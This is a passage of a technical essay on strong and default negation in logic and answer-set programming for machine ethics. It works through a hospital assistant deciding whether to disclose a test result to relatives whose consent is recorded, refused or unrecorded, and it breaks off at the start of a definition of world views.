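# Strong negation and answer-set programming: separating what is morally unknown from what is morally false

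## Missing information in rule-based moral reasoning

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines that can work out which of their possible actions is ethically best and choose it. Some researchers in the field use logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules that a computer applies to recorded facts to reach conclusions. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) surveys their work. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia formalised Aristotelian rules, Kant's categorical imperative and Constant's objection to Kant. A system named MedEthEx advises on medical dilemmas, and another, EthEl, takes ethical duties into account when reminding elderly patients to take their medication. Dyoub and colleagues favour logic programs partly because people can read the rules and check why a system decided as it did, and partly because logic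 programs easily express exceptions, which moral rules tend to have. Much of this work uses answer-set programming, in which a solver computes one or more answer sets (consistent sets of conclusions that the rules support without circular justification).

A rule-based program may not conclude that an action is permissible either because its rules forbid the action or because its rules and records contain nothing relevant. A nurse who lacks relevant guidance can usually notice this and ask someone. Whether a program can do the same depends first on what "not" means in the language of its rules.

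### Facts, rules and queries

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into the kind of logic that underlies the programming language Prolog. A rule in this logic has one conclusion and any number of conditions, as in "A if B and C and D". A fact, such as "Peter was born in the U.K.", is a rule with no conditions. A query has conditions but no conclusion, and the program tries to show that the conditions hold.

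A hospital patient has had a test, and a software assistant answers relatives who telephone for the result. Under its policy, the assistant may tell a relative the result if the patient consented to sharing it with that relative, and may not if the patient refused. Three relatives call. The patient consented to sharing the result with Ana and refused to share it with Ben. The record contains nothing about Carl.

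```
may_tell(R) :- consented(R).

consented(ana).
refused(ben).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the capital R stands for any relative, and the lower-case names stand for particular people. Given the query `may_tell(ana)`, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion, finds the first line, and replaces R with `ana`. It then has to show `consented(ana)`, which is in the record, so the query succeeds. A derivation that an action is permissible is just a chain of rules leading from recorded facts to a statement that the hospital has chosen to read as permission.

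The queries `may_tell(ben)` and `may_tell(carl)` both fail at the same point. Each requires a fact about consent, but the program contains no such fact for either person and has no other rule to try. The program does contain the fact `refused(ben)`, but neither query uses it.

### What a failed proof means

Programmers wanted to do something with failures of this kind almost from the start. According to Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017), in *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming*, the Prolog system developed in Marseille acquired a rule for drawing negative conclusions from them as early as 1975. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, gave the rule its standard statement: infer not-P if every possible proof of P fails. In a program the result is an operator, default negation, written `not p`, which is true when the program gives no support for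 p. The hospital could use it to tell the assistant when to keep quiet:

```
withhold(R) :- not may_tell(R).
```

Denecker and colleagues point out that the inference was at first an embarrassment, because the rules then in use entailed no negative statements. Ordinary logic cannot derive "may not tell Carl" from "may tell if consented" and a list of consents. Yet in many applications the unsound conclusions were plainly right.

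If a railway timetable lists trains from Leeds to York only at 9.15 and 10.15, a traveller can correctly conclude that no train runs at 9.40. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, treat the timetable as the classic case of this reasoning, because it lists the connections that exist and leaves the absence of others implicit. A timetable could in theory also list every train that does not run, but it would be too long to be useful.

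Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave this way of reading a list its name and its exact form. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever a database cannot show to be true counts as false. Formally, for every atomic statement A (a single predicate applied to named individuals) that the database DB does not prove, one adds its negation:

DB ⊬ A  ⇒  add ¬A

Reiter's 1978 paper, published in the same volume as Clark's, uses the example of a table of four teachers and three students with four entries for who teaches whom. Under ordinary logic, a query for who does not teach student B returns nobody. The table has no entry for teacher c with student B, but a missing entry proves nothing, so whether c teaches B remains unknown. Getting the expected answer, c and d, would require listing the eight negative facts alongside the four positive ones, and in a realistic database the negative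 facts outnumber the positive ones by far more. The closed-world assumption makes this listing unnecessary by treating every missing entry as false.

Reiter states that the convention assumes complete knowledge of every predicate: "There are no gaps in our knowledge." If the school did not know whether teacher a teaches student C, it could not leave the entry blank, because the blank would mean no. The traveller's inference is sound only because the railway lists all its trains, and the logic provides no way to check that it does.

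Missing information sometimes leads to a contradiction under the closed-world assumption. Suppose a nurse notes that the patient consented to informing one of two sisters, but not which one. Consent can't be proved for either sister, so the closed-world assumption adds a denial for each, and the two denials together contradict the note. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent Horn database, where no clause offers alternatives in this way. The hospital program is such a database, so it stays consistent under the closed-world assumption, but it may still be wrong about Carl, since the patient may have wanted him to know and nobody wrote it down.

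### Why a moral code is seldom a timetable

The no-gaps condition is hard to meet for a list of moral rules. Dyoub and colleagues argue that experts can hardly write rules detailed enough to cover all possible situations. Professional codes use terms such as confidentiality, honesty and empathy, whose meaning shifts with the context, and many morally relevant decisions are impossible to foresee in full. Law has the same difficulty, although it is more definite than ethics. Sergot and colleagues considered the closed-world assumption safe wherever an Act lists all the cases in which a concept applies, but they warned that it is notoriously hard to find every legal provision that might bear on a case. If there were a route to British citizenship outside the British Nationality Act, a program containing only that Act's rules would wrongly classify everyone who had taken that route as a non-citizen.

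*The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, by Kowalski, explains that default negation turns "if" into "if and only if". A rule written as "may tell if consented" then means "may tell if and only if consented", whether or not its writer intended that. Parliament did intend this reading in one place, section 37(4) of the Nationality Act, which provides that nobody shall have the status of a Commonwealth citizen or British subject except under the Act. Kowalski took this section as a model and proposed that programs should apply default negation only to concepts whose definitions somebody has expressly declared complete.

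A hospital probably could not sign such a declaration for `may_tell`, because the single rule leaves out other possible grounds for disclosure, such as a court order, a legal guardian's authority or an outbreak of infectious disease. The list of consents is a better candidate. If a ward asked every patient on admission to name everyone who may have news of them, a name's absence from the list would be informative, as a train's absence from the timetable is.

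Perhaps silence ought to count as a refusal in matters of confidentiality, and one can object that the problem is therefore overstated. But treating silence as a refusal is a third rule, about relatives whom the patient never mentioned, and the hospital can debate that rule and write it down. Default negation puts the rule into effect without anyone having adopted it, and in a different program, discussed below, it puts the opposite rule into effect in the same way.

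A case like Carl's can arise in more than one way. Denecker and colleagues discuss a school that awards scholarships based on grades and minority status, an example they take from Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz. The school cannot decide about Brit, who belongs to a minority, because her grades are missing from its records. It cannot decide about David either, even though his data are complete, because the policy does not cover non-minority students with fair grades. Carl could be in either position. The patient may have made a decision about him that a clerk failed to enter, in which case correcting the record would settle the question. Or the patient may never have thought about Carl, in which case no record will help, because the policy covers only consent and refusal.

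### Ben and Carl get the same answer

The first program withholds the result from Ben, whom the patient refused. It withholds the result from Carl in the same way, and its output does not distinguish the two cases. The second half of the policy, which covers refusals, affects neither answer. It cannot be encoded as written, because rules of this type cannot have a negative conclusion such as "may not tell". Adding the condition `not refused(R)` to the first rule would not change either answer, because Ben and Carl already fail that rule for lack of consent.

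A programmer might start from the refusals instead:

```
forbidden(R) :- refused(R).
may_tell(R)  :- not forbidden(R).
```

This version makes permission out of a missing prohibition, which goes by the name of implicit permission. It is a respectable choice. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, define permission in general in much this way, as the absence of any derivable prohibition. With the same records, the two programs part company over Carl:

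| Relative | What the record holds | Program built on consent | Program built on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | consent | tell | tell |
| Ben | refusal | withhold | withhold |
| Carl | nothing | withhold | tell |

Neither author considered Carl, so the choice of starting point decided his case. If the assistant tells him the result and the patient would have objected, it has broken a confidence and cannot undo the disclosure. If it withholds the result and the patient would have wanted him to have it, Carl goes without information he may need to arrange care for the following week. He may also believe that his parent chose to exclude him, because the assistant tells him exactly what it tells Ben.

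A cautious designer will probably prefer the first program, because the assistant can still share later what it withholds now. That is often right, but it depends on the consequences of the answer. In one case under the Nationality Act, the negative default causes harm. Under section 1(2), a newborn infant found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent, meaning a British citizen or someone settled in the country, "unless the contrary is shown". Sergot and colleagues wrote this condition with two negations, as not (the infant was not born to a qualifying parent). Suppose a programmer reads both as default negation, and nobody knows who the parents are. The program cannot prove that a parent qualifies, so the inner statement, that the infant was not born to a qualifying parent, succeeds. The outer negation then fails, and the infant does not get citizenship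 under the section. Sergot and colleagues observe that this result is the opposite of the Act's purpose.

The problem in all these cases is that `not p` is true if p is false or unknown, as Gupta and colleagues put it. Denecker and colleagues show that people can read the same program either way. In one of their examples, a man has lost touch with his family after an earthquake, and a rule makes him unhappy if not (his family is safe). The rule describes his situation well if the condition means "he does not know that they are safe". If it is read as "they are not safe", his lack of knowledge is taken to mean that they are in danger. The program computes the same result under both readings. In the hospital case, "the assistant has no proof that the patient consented to Carl" is true, while "the patient did not consent to Carl" may well be false, and a person reading the output cannot tell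 which is meant.

Sergot and colleagues correctly recognized that in the infant's case the outer "not" should mean failure to prove and the inner "not" should mean falsity. Their Prolog offered only failure to prove, so they replaced the inner negation with a separate positive statement that the program had to establish. The same device would work for Carl. A program with one rule for `may_tell` and an independent rule for `forbidden` derives `may_tell` for Ana, `forbidden` for Ben and neither for Carl. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added a second negation to the language so that programmers need not invent a new predicate for each concept they may want to deny.

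Getting the assistant to ask someone is a separate problem. The nationality program asked its user questions, but only about conditions, such as a date of birth, that its designers had arranged for the user to supply. Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors, whose work Dyoub and colleagues describe, wanted robots to suspend their operation and ask for human guidance when their automated reasoning fails. With default negation, though, the reasoning about Carl does not fail in a way that would trigger such a request, because the program derives `withhold(carl)` and finishes. It remains to be seen whether a program can represent Carl's case as unknown and, if it can, whether that makes it ask anyone before it acts.

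## Strong negation, default negation and the stable-model test

The negation that Gelfond and Lifschitz added to the language in 1991 is strong negation, written `-p`, which is true only when the program derives that p is false. A rule may have `-p` as its conclusion, so the hospital can now encode the half of its policy that covers refusals:

```
permitted(tell(R))  :- consented(R).
-permitted(tell(R)) :- refused(R).
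ask(R) :- relative(R), not permitted(tell(R)), not -permitted(tell(R)).

relative(ana).   relative(ben).   relative(carl).
consented(ana).  refused(ben).
```

The predicate `permitted` applies to actions, such as telling Ana the result, so the hospital could later use it for other actions. Under the third rule, which contains both negations, the assistant should ask the patient about a relative if the program supports neither the permission nor the prohibition.

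A program's conclusions depend on which of its `not` conditions are true, which in turn depends on the program's conclusions. This circularity is easy to resolve here, because the first two rules contain no `not` and we can apply them first. In some other programs, two rules each apply only if the other fails, so neither can come first.

### The stable-model test

In 1988, Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, dealt with the circle by starting from a guess and checking whether the guess reproduces itself:

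1. Write out a copy of each rule for every name its variables could stand for. Then guess a set S of statements as the program's complete list of conclusions.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition `not p` for some p in S, since the guess makes that condition false.
3. Remove the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules, since the guess makes them true.
4. Start from the facts and apply the simplified rules until they yield nothing new. If the result is exactly S, then S is a stable model of the program.

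The program left after steps 2 and 3 is called the reduct. It contains no default negation, so the circularity is gone and the rules have a single smallest set of conclusions.

In the 1988 version, S contains only atomic statements. The 1991 version lets S contain literals, a literal being an atomic statement or its strong negation, and the sets that pass the test are the answer sets. Suppose every rule of a program P has the form `L0 :- L1, …, Lm, not Lm+1, …, not Ln`, where each L is a literal. Then, in the form that Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, gives the definition:

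Pˢ = { L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₘ | the rule is in P and none of Lₘ₊₁, …, Lₙ is in S }

S is an answer set of P ⇔ S is a minimal set satisfying Pˢ, and S never contains both p and -p

Gelfond and Lifschitz explained the test by describing stable models, in a phrase borrowed from the logician Robert Moore, as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold" with the program as premises. An agent who believes p can ignore any rule that requires `not p`, and an agent who does not believe p can treat that condition as met. The agent's beliefs are rational if the premises, simplified in this way, yield exactly those beliefs. Taking the smallest set in step 4 excludes any belief that no rule supports.

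Some programs have no stable model because every guess fails the test. With the single rule `p :- not p`, guessing that p is absent yields p, and guessing that p is present deletes the rule and yields nothing. Other programs have more than one stable model. For example, `p :- not q` together with `q :- not p` has {p} and {q}. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz considered their semantics inapplicable to both kinds of program. Lierler dates the change of view to 1999, when Marek and Truszczyński, and also Niemelä, proposed writing programs so that each stable model encodes one solution to a search problem. Answer-set programming grew out of that proposal. The reduct is one of several ways to define stable models. Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* reviews others that agree with it on ordinary Prolog-style programs.

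### Ana, Ben and Carl again

The hospital program has nine rules and five facts when written out for three relatives. The guess to be tested consists of the five facts plus `permitted(tell(ana))`, `-permitted(tell(ben))` and `ask(carl)`. Only the three copies of the third rule contain `not`, so only they can change during the test.

The copy for Ana requires `not permitted(tell(ana))`. The guess contains `permitted(tell(ana))`, so step 2 deletes the rule. The copy for Ben requires `not -permitted(tell(ben))`, and the guess contains `-permitted(tell(ben))`, so that rule goes as well. The guess contains neither literal for Carl. His copy survives, and step 3 removes its two `not` conditions. Along with the five facts, the reduct is:

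```
permitted(tell(ana))   :- consented(ana).
permitted(tell(ben))   :- consented(ben).
permitted(tell(carl))  :- consented(carl).
-permitted(tell(ana))  :- refused(ana).
-permitted(tell(ben))  :- refused(ben).
-permitted(tell(carl)) :- refused(carl).
ask(carl)              :- relative(carl).
```

The facts satisfy the conditions of the first, fifth and seventh rules, which yield `permitted(tell(ana))`, `-permitted(tell(ben))` and `ask(carl)`. No other rule applies. The result equals the guess, so the guess is an answer set.

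Suppose the guess had contained `permitted(tell(carl))` instead of `ask(carl)`. The reduct would then have no rule for asking about Carl, and its only rule for permitting disclosure to him would still require a recorded consent. Step 4 would produce neither statement, so the guess would fail. A guess with nothing about Carl also fails, because the reduct then yields `ask(carl)`, which the guess lacks. The program has only one answer set. The rules about permission contain no `not`, so they appear unchanged in every reduct and always produce the same conclusions about Ana and Ben and none about Carl.

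| Relative | `permitted` | `-permitted` | `not permitted` | `not -permitted` | `ask` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | derived | – | false | true | – |
| Ben | – | derived | true | false | – |
| Carl | – | – | true | true | derived |

The program can now give three answers when asked whether the assistant may tell someone. In a passage Lierler quotes from their 1991 paper, Gelfond and Lifschitz specify that a program with one answer set should answer yes if the set contains the statement, no if it contains the statement's strong negation, and unknown if it contains neither. They note that a statement missing from a stable model of the older kind is false, whereas nothing is known about a statement if both it and its strong negation are missing from an answer set.

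Lierler takes "unknown" to mean that the statement is true in some of the states of affairs that the reasoner considers possible and false in others. That describes Carl well if a clerk failed to enter the patient's decision about him. It fits less well if the patient never made a decision, because there may then be no fact about permission that the program lacks. The answer set is the same in both situations.

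The `ask` rule has the same form as one in Gelfond and Lifschitz's scholarship program, the source of the earlier example of Brit and David. Alferes and Pereira's 1996 monograph, *Reasoning with Logic Programming*, works through a version in which a committee interviews any student whose eligibility the program leaves undetermined. Ann has fair grades and her file contains nothing about whether she belongs to a minority, so the program derives `interview(ann)`. Completing her file would settle her eligibility only if she does belong to a minority. Otherwise she would be in David's position, and the committee would have to decide.

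### Crossing the railway

The usual illustration of the two negations comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. A school bus may cross the railway tracks if no train is approaching. A programmer could write either of these rules:

```
cross :- not train.
cross :- -train.
```

Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming*, paraphrase the first as crossing if one has no information about a train coming, and the second as crossing if one has evidence that no train is coming. The rules differ in one case out of three:

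| What the program has derived | `cross :- not train` | `cross :- -train` |
|---|---|---|
| a train is approaching | does not cross | does not cross |
| no train is approaching | crosses | crosses |
| neither | crosses | does not cross |

Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, in *Answer Set Programming*, point out that the first rule does respond to new information, since adding `train` to the program removes the conclusion `cross`. But a train can kill the agent before the agent perceives it and the program is updated, so they prefer the second rule for critical situations. Alferes and Pereira add a companion rule, `wait :- not -train`, under which the driver waits unless he is sure the line is clear.

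The condition `not -p`, which holds when the program does not derive that p is false, also repairs the rule about abandoned infants in the British Nationality Act, which Alferes and Pereira use as an example. With the condition written as `not -born_to_qualifying_parent`, a child whose parents are unknown gets citizenship, because the program cannot derive that the child was not born to a qualifying parent.

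With strong negation, the bus crosses only if something establishes `-train`. A lookout who checks the line in both directions can establish it. If a programmer finds that the bus never moves and adds the rule `-train :- not train`, the bus will cross whenever it would have crossed under the first encoding.

### The closed-world assumption as an optional rule

That last rule is the closed-world assumption for a single predicate. Reiter's convention applied the assumption to the whole database. In the 1991 language, a programmer chooses which predicates it covers by adding `-p :- not p` for each one. Gelfond and Lifschitz observe, in another passage Lierler reproduces, that a program containing this rule can use `not p` and `-p` interchangeably in the conditions of its other rules. Without the rule, the two differ. A railway could add the rule for its timetable and leave it out for reports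 of obstacles on the line.

Suppose the hospital adds the rule for permissions:

```
-permitted(tell(R)) :- relative(R), not permitted(tell(R)).
```

Ana's case is unchanged, because the program derives permission to tell her and the new rule's condition fails. Telling Ben was already forbidden. For Carl, the program derives no permission, so the new rule derives a prohibition. The single answer set now contains `-permitted(tell(carl))` and no longer contains `ask(carl)`. The `ask` rule is still in the program, but it can no longer apply to anyone on the list of relatives, since each of them now has either a permission or a prohibition. A colleague who reads only the `ask` rule would expect the assistant to ask about Carl.

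The mirror image treats the absence of a prohibition as a permission:

```
permitted(tell(R)) :- relative(R), not -permitted(tell(R)).
```

With this rule alone, the assistant may tell Carl, and again it asks nobody. The pattern is useful where the negative cases are easier to list. Alferes and Pereira use it to identify the end points of a network. A vertex with an outgoing arc is not terminal, and every vertex that the program cannot show to be non-terminal is terminal. The inference is sound if the list of arcs is complete. Similarly, the mirror-image rule suits the hospital only if its list of refusals is complete and the hospital wants silence to count as consent. These two rules reproduce the two programs that gave different answers about Carl under default negation alone, but each assumption is now written as a line that the hospital can inspect and delete.

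If the program contains both rules, each one applies to Carl only if the other does not. Four guesses about him are possible. If we guess that telling him is permitted, step 2 deletes the first rule, step 3 reduces the second to `permitted(tell(carl)) :- relative(carl)`, and the reduct yields the permission. The guess that telling him is forbidden succeeds in the same way, with the rules exchanged. If the guess contains neither literal, both rules remain and yield both a permission and a prohibition, which does not match the guess. A guess containing both literals is inconsistent, and it also makes step 2 delete both rules. The program therefore has two answer sets. In both, Ana may have the result and Ben may not, but one permits telling Carl and the other forbids it.

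Neither answer set contains `ask(carl)`, because the `ask` rule applies only when a verdict is missing within a single answer set, and each of these sets has a verdict on Carl. Eiter and colleagues describe the normal way of using a solver as encoding the problem, computing some answer set and reading a solution from it. An assistant built this way would tell or refuse Carl depending on which set the solver returned first. It would have to compare the sets to detect the disagreement. A cautious consequence holds in every answer set and a brave consequence holds in at least one, so the permission to tell Carl and the prohibition are both brave but not cautious. The rules considered so far cannot test for this within the program, but epistemic specifications, the subject of the next section, add operators that can.

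### Contradictory records

Suppose the patient changes his mind about Ben, and a clerk enters `consented(ben)` without removing `refused(ben)`. In the original program, without the closed-world rules, the first rule now yields `permitted(tell(ben))` and the second yields `-permitted(tell(ben))`. Neither rule contains `not`, so both appear in every reduct. No consistent set can satisfy both rules given these facts, so the program has no answer set.

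The loss affects everyone. Ana's record is in order, but the program no longer derives that she may have the result, and it no longer derives `ask(carl)`. Under the original 1991 definition, such a program does have an answer set, containing every literal in the language. Pearce keeps that part of the definition in *Answer Sets and Nonmonotonic S4* (1994), while Eiter and colleagues admit only consistent sets. The difference hardly matters for the hospital, because a set in which the assistant both may and may not tell Ana is as useless as no set.

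If a program has no answer sets, every statement holds vacuously in all of them and so counts as a cautious consequence. A system that discloses a result whenever permission holds in every answer set would therefore disclose it to Ben and Carl unless it first checked that an answer set exists.

Solvers detect the clash by a simple translation. As Eiter and colleagues describe it, one replaces `-p` with an atom that has a new name, such as `neg_p`, and adds a rule:

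```
falsity :- not falsity, p, neg_p.
```

If p and `neg_p` are both true, this rule reduces to `falsity :- not falsity`, which has the same form as `p :- not p` and leaves the program with no stable model. If either is absent, the rule never applies. The stable models of the translated program are the answer sets of the original. In most solvers, a constraint can produce the same effect. A constraint is a rule with conditions and no conclusion, and it rules out any set that meets the conditions.

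So strong negation is close to the device that Sergot and colleagues used in 1986, a separate predicate such as `forbidden` with its own rules, but it adds the constraint against contradiction. Without that constraint, the muddled record about Ben yields both `may_tell(ben)` and `forbidden(ben)`, and an assistant that looks up only the first will tell him. Alferes and Pereira make the same complaint about representing "penguins do not fly" with a predicate `no_fly`, since nothing then connects it with `fly`. With the constraint, the contradiction stops the program completely instead of going unnoticed. I think that is the better failure for an assistant that handles confidential results, provided that somebody is alerted when it happens.

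Programmers can prevent many of these stops by writing a general rule so that it yields to exceptions. Section 40 of the Nationality Act allows the Secretary of State to deprive certain people of citizenship in subsection (1), and forbids it in some cases in subsection (5). Alferes and Pereira read the two as "P if Q" and "not P if R", with the second an exception to the first. Translated literally, they contradict each other whenever Q and R both hold. Adding the condition `not -p` to the first rule removes the conflict, because the permission then applies only where no prohibition is derivable. The hospital could do the same:

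```
permitted(tell(R)) :- consented(R), not -permitted(tell(R)).
```

With both entries on file, Ben is forbidden, and Ana and Carl regain their old statuses. The hospital has decided that a refusal outweighs a consent, even if the consent is more recent. A later section covers conflicts between whole policies, where it is less clear which rule should yield. One general repair comes from Balduccini and Gelfond's *Logic Programs with Consistency-Restoring Rules*, which extends the language with reserve rules that a program may use only when its ordinary rules would leave it without an answer set.

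### Why "p or -p" is not a law

Gelfond and Lifschitz called the second negation "classical", and the name misleads. In classical logic, every statement is either true or false, so "p or not p" holds whatever p is. If b follows from a and also follows from the negation of a, then b is true. Alferes and Pereira show that this argument fails for logic programs. Suppose the hospital wants a log of all calls and a programmer writes one rule for each verdict:

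```
log(R) :- permitted(tell(R)).
log(R) :- -permitted(tell(R)).
```

The assistant logs the calls from Ana and Ben but not Carl's, because the answer set contains neither condition for him. Making the two cases exhaustive requires an explicit rule with alternatives in its conclusion, "permitted or -permitted, for each relative". This rule produces one answer set in which telling Carl is permitted and another in which it is forbidden, as the two closed-world rules did.

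Rules also work in one direction only. In classical logic, "if the patient refused, telling is forbidden" and "telling Ana is permitted" together imply that the patient did not refuse Ana, but the hospital program does not derive `-refused(ana)`. The 1991 paper gives an abstract example, which Lierler quotes. The rules `p :- -q` and `q :- -p` would be equivalent if `:-` and `-` had their classical meanings. But when the fact `-p` is added to each rule to form two programs, the one with `q :- -p` yields `q`, and the one with `p :- -q` yields nothing new.

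The word "classical" came from a comparison with Reiter's default logic. The same paper showed that the answer sets of a program correspond to the conclusions of a theory in that logic, and the translation turns the second negation into classical negation. Pearce argued that the constructive logic David Nelson published in 1949 gives a better account of the second negation.

In constructive logic, a statement is true only if some construction establishes it. In intuitionistic logic, the best-known system of this kind, "not p" means that assuming p leads to an absurdity. Nelson wanted a direct notion of falsity, in which refuting a statement requires its own construction, as proving it does. Fandinno and Fariñas del Cerro (2022), in *Abstract argumentation and answer set programming*, present his logic with two records, one of the atoms established as true and one of the atoms established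 as false. A conjunction is false if either part is established as false, a disjunction is false only if both parts are, and "if p then q" is false if p is established as true and q as false. An atom may be missing from both records, so "p or -p" is not a law. The version called N3 doesn't allow an atom to appear in both records, but N4 does, so in N4 an atom can be both true and false without every other statement following.

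The hospital's policy works the same way. The consents establish permissions, the refusals establish prohibitions, and neither list is defined as whatever the other leaves out. Pearce proved that, for a program without default negation, a formula built with "and", "or" and strong negation holds in all the program's answer sets exactly when Nelson's logic derives it from the rules. Strong negation is called "strong" because in Nelson's logic it implies the weaker intuitionistic negation.

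Default negation needs more than Nelson's logic, because adding a fact to a program can remove one of its conclusions, which never happens in Nelson's logic. Pearce's solution, published in 1996, was equilibrium logic. It evaluates a program at two sets of literals, H ("here") and T ("there"), where H is a subset of T. A condition `not p` is true if p is absent from T. A set T is an equilibrium model if the pair (T, T) satisfies every rule and no pair (H, T) with a smaller H does.

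T is the guess, and we search for a smaller H instead of computing the smallest set. In the failed guess, telling Carl is permitted without any recorded consent. If we leave that permission in T but drop it from H, every rule is still satisfied, because none requires the permission and T still switches off the `ask` rule for Carl. This H is smaller than T, so T is not an equilibrium model. The consistent equilibrium models of a program are exactly its answer sets, as Fandinno and Fariñas del Cerro state.

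The logical treatment also lets programmers apply strong negation to whole formulas, whereas standard answer-set programming allows it only in front of an atom. Aguado and colleagues consider an alarm that should sound if any of three expected trains is known to be missing. The standard language needs three rules for this, or one rule listing three alternatives. Their version of strong negation can instead be applied once, to "train 1 and train 2 and train 3". It differs from Nelson's version when applied to an implication or a default negation, but both give the same answer sets for the hospital program, which applies strong negation only to atoms.

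### A third truth value and the coherence principle

The Portuguese researchers Alferes and Pereira, who took a different route, object that some reasonable programs have no answer set. They also object that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even for programs without variables, which means no known method is fast in all cases. Their third objection is that following the rules that lead to a query is not always enough to answer it, because other parts of the program may determine the answer.

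Carl's case illustrates the last objection. Take the program with both closed-world rules, in which one answer set permits telling him and the other forbids it. Now add a rule that the hospital sends a letter to any relative whom it may not tell, and the fact that Carl is not to be sent letters:

```
letter(R) :- -permitted(tell(R)).
-letter(carl).
```

The answer set that forbids telling Carl now contains both `letter(carl)` and `-letter(carl)`, so it is rejected as contradictory. Only the other answer set remains, and the program concludes with no sign of doubt that the assistant may give Carl the test result because he does not get letters.

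Alferes and Pereira start instead from the well-founded semantics, which gives every program without strong negation a single model in which each statement is true, false or undefined. For example, in the pair `p :- not q` and `q :- not p`, both p and q are undefined because the rules give no reason to prefer one over the other. For finite programs without function symbols, a computer can find the model in polynomial time.

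Strong negation cannot be added to this system just by renaming `-p` as a new atom. Take the program `a :- not b`, `b :- not a` and the fact `-a`. If `-a` is only a new name, a and b both come out undefined, even though the program states that a is false. Alferes and Pereira therefore require that `not p` hold whenever `-p` holds, which they call the coherence principle. Then `-a` gives `not a`, and the second rule yields b. Answer sets satisfy the principle automatically, because a consistent set that contains `-a` cannot contain a. In a system with a third truth value, the principle has to be built in, and the resulting semantics is known as WFSX.

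WFSX gives the same result as the stable-model test for the original hospital program, and derives `ask(carl)`. With both closed-world rules present, it makes the permission and the prohibition for Carl undefined, with or without the two lines about letters. I think this reports what the hospital has decided about Carl more faithfully than either answer set does. But `ask(carl)` is undefined as well, because its conditions `not permitted(tell(carl))` and `not -permitted(tell(carl))` are true when no rule supports a permission or a prohibition for him, but undefined when the rules form a tie. Software that relies on `ask(carl)` being true will therefore never ask, unless someone has also programmed it to treat an undefined permission as a reason to ask.

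## Epistemic specifications: asking what holds in every answer set

A fourth relative, Dina, telephones the hospital. The patient filled in a form about her, but it is illegible, and the clerk can make out only that one of the two boxes has a tick in it. The 1991 language of Gelfond and Lifschitz allows alternatives in the conclusion of a rule, so the clerk can record exactly this much:

```
relative(dina).
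consented(dina) or refused(dina).
```

With such rules, the reduct may have several smallest sets of conclusions instead of one, so a guess passes the stable-model test if it equals any of them.

The hospital program then has two answer sets. Both contain all the earlier conclusions, including `ask(carl)`. One adds `consented(dina)` and `permitted(tell(dina))`, and the other adds `refused(dina)` and `-permitted(tell(dina))`. Each set contains a verdict on Dina, so `ask(dina)` appears in neither, just as `ask(carl)` disappeared under the two closed-world rules.

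The assistant therefore asks about Carl, for whom the hospital has no record, but not about Dina, whose record is damaged, even though her status is no less uncertain. *Logic programming and reasoning with incomplete information* (Gelfond 1994) defines the answer to a query as yes if every answer set contains the statement, no if every answer set contains its strong negation, and unknown otherwise. By this definition, whether the assistant may tell Dina is unknown.

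The word `or` is not to blame. As Gelfond remarks about a similar case, a pair of rules with default negation has the same effect:

```
consented(dina) :- not refused(dina).
refused(dina)   :- not consented(dina).
```

A solver evaluates `not` within one answer set at a time, but Dina's uncertainty lies in a difference between two answer sets.

An ordinary solver can detect disagreement between answer sets from outside the program. Fandinno, Faber and Gelfond (2021), in *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications*, describe adding a constraint that rules out every answer set containing the statement, then checking whether any remain. With the constraint `:- permitted(tell(dina)).` one answer set remains, so permission does not hold in all of them. The same test on the prohibition leaves the other set. Two runs are enough to show that Dina's case is open, provided the program had an answer set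 to begin with.

But the result of those runs is not a statement in the program, so no rule can use it. If the hospital wants a pending question to block the routine letter to Dina, or to put her on the ward sister's list, a programmer has to write that part of the policy in other software. According to Fandinno and colleagues, the difficulty arises when a program should derive something new from the fact that an answer is missing.

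### The operators K and M

Michael Gelfond had put the test into the language thirty years earlier, in *Strong Introspection* (1991), by adding two operators. `K p` is true if p holds in every answer set, and `M p` is true if p holds in at least one. `K` stands for what a reasoner who accepts the program knows, and `M` for what the reasoner may believe. A program whose rules can contain these operators is an epistemic specification.

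The 1994 paper defines truth relative to a pair (A, W), where A is a collection of sets of literals and W is the set currently under examination:

p is true ⇔ p ∈ W

K F is true ⇔ F is true in every member of A

M F is true ⇔ F is true in at least one member of A

W appears only in the first line, so a condition that begins with K or M has the same truth value whichever member of A the solver is examining, which is what the `ask` rule lacked. Such a condition is also always either true or false, so strong and default negation are equivalent in front of it. Gelfond used strong negation, but later authors mostly write `not K`, and the examples here use that form.

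`not K consented(R)` is true for both Carl and Dina, since neither has a consent in every answer set. `not M consented(R)` is true only for Carl, because one answer set contains a consent for Dina.

When F is a longer formula, the position of K matters. In one of Gelfond's examples, a university department's database records that Sam or John teaches the Pascal course. "K (somebody teaches Pascal)" is true, because each answer set contains a teacher. "There is somebody of whom K (he teaches Pascal)" is false, because the teacher differs between the sets. The department can therefore promise students the course but can't tell them who will teach it. The nurse's note about the two sisters, which contradicted Reiter's closed-world assumption, has the same structure, because the hospital knows that one of them has the patient's consent but doesn't know which.

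The 1991 paper's title refers to a contrast with Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic, which also has an operator meaning "it is known that". Gelfond calls Moore's operator local because its truth depends on a single set of beliefs, whereas the truth of a K statement depends on the whole collection of belief sets.

### The 1994 reduct and world views

Rules with K bring back the circularity that the stable-model test removed. Whether `K p` is true depends on the program's answer sets, and the answer sets depend on which rules apply. Gelfond used the same remedy one level up, guessing the entire collection of answer sets at once:

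1. Guess a collection A of sets of literals.
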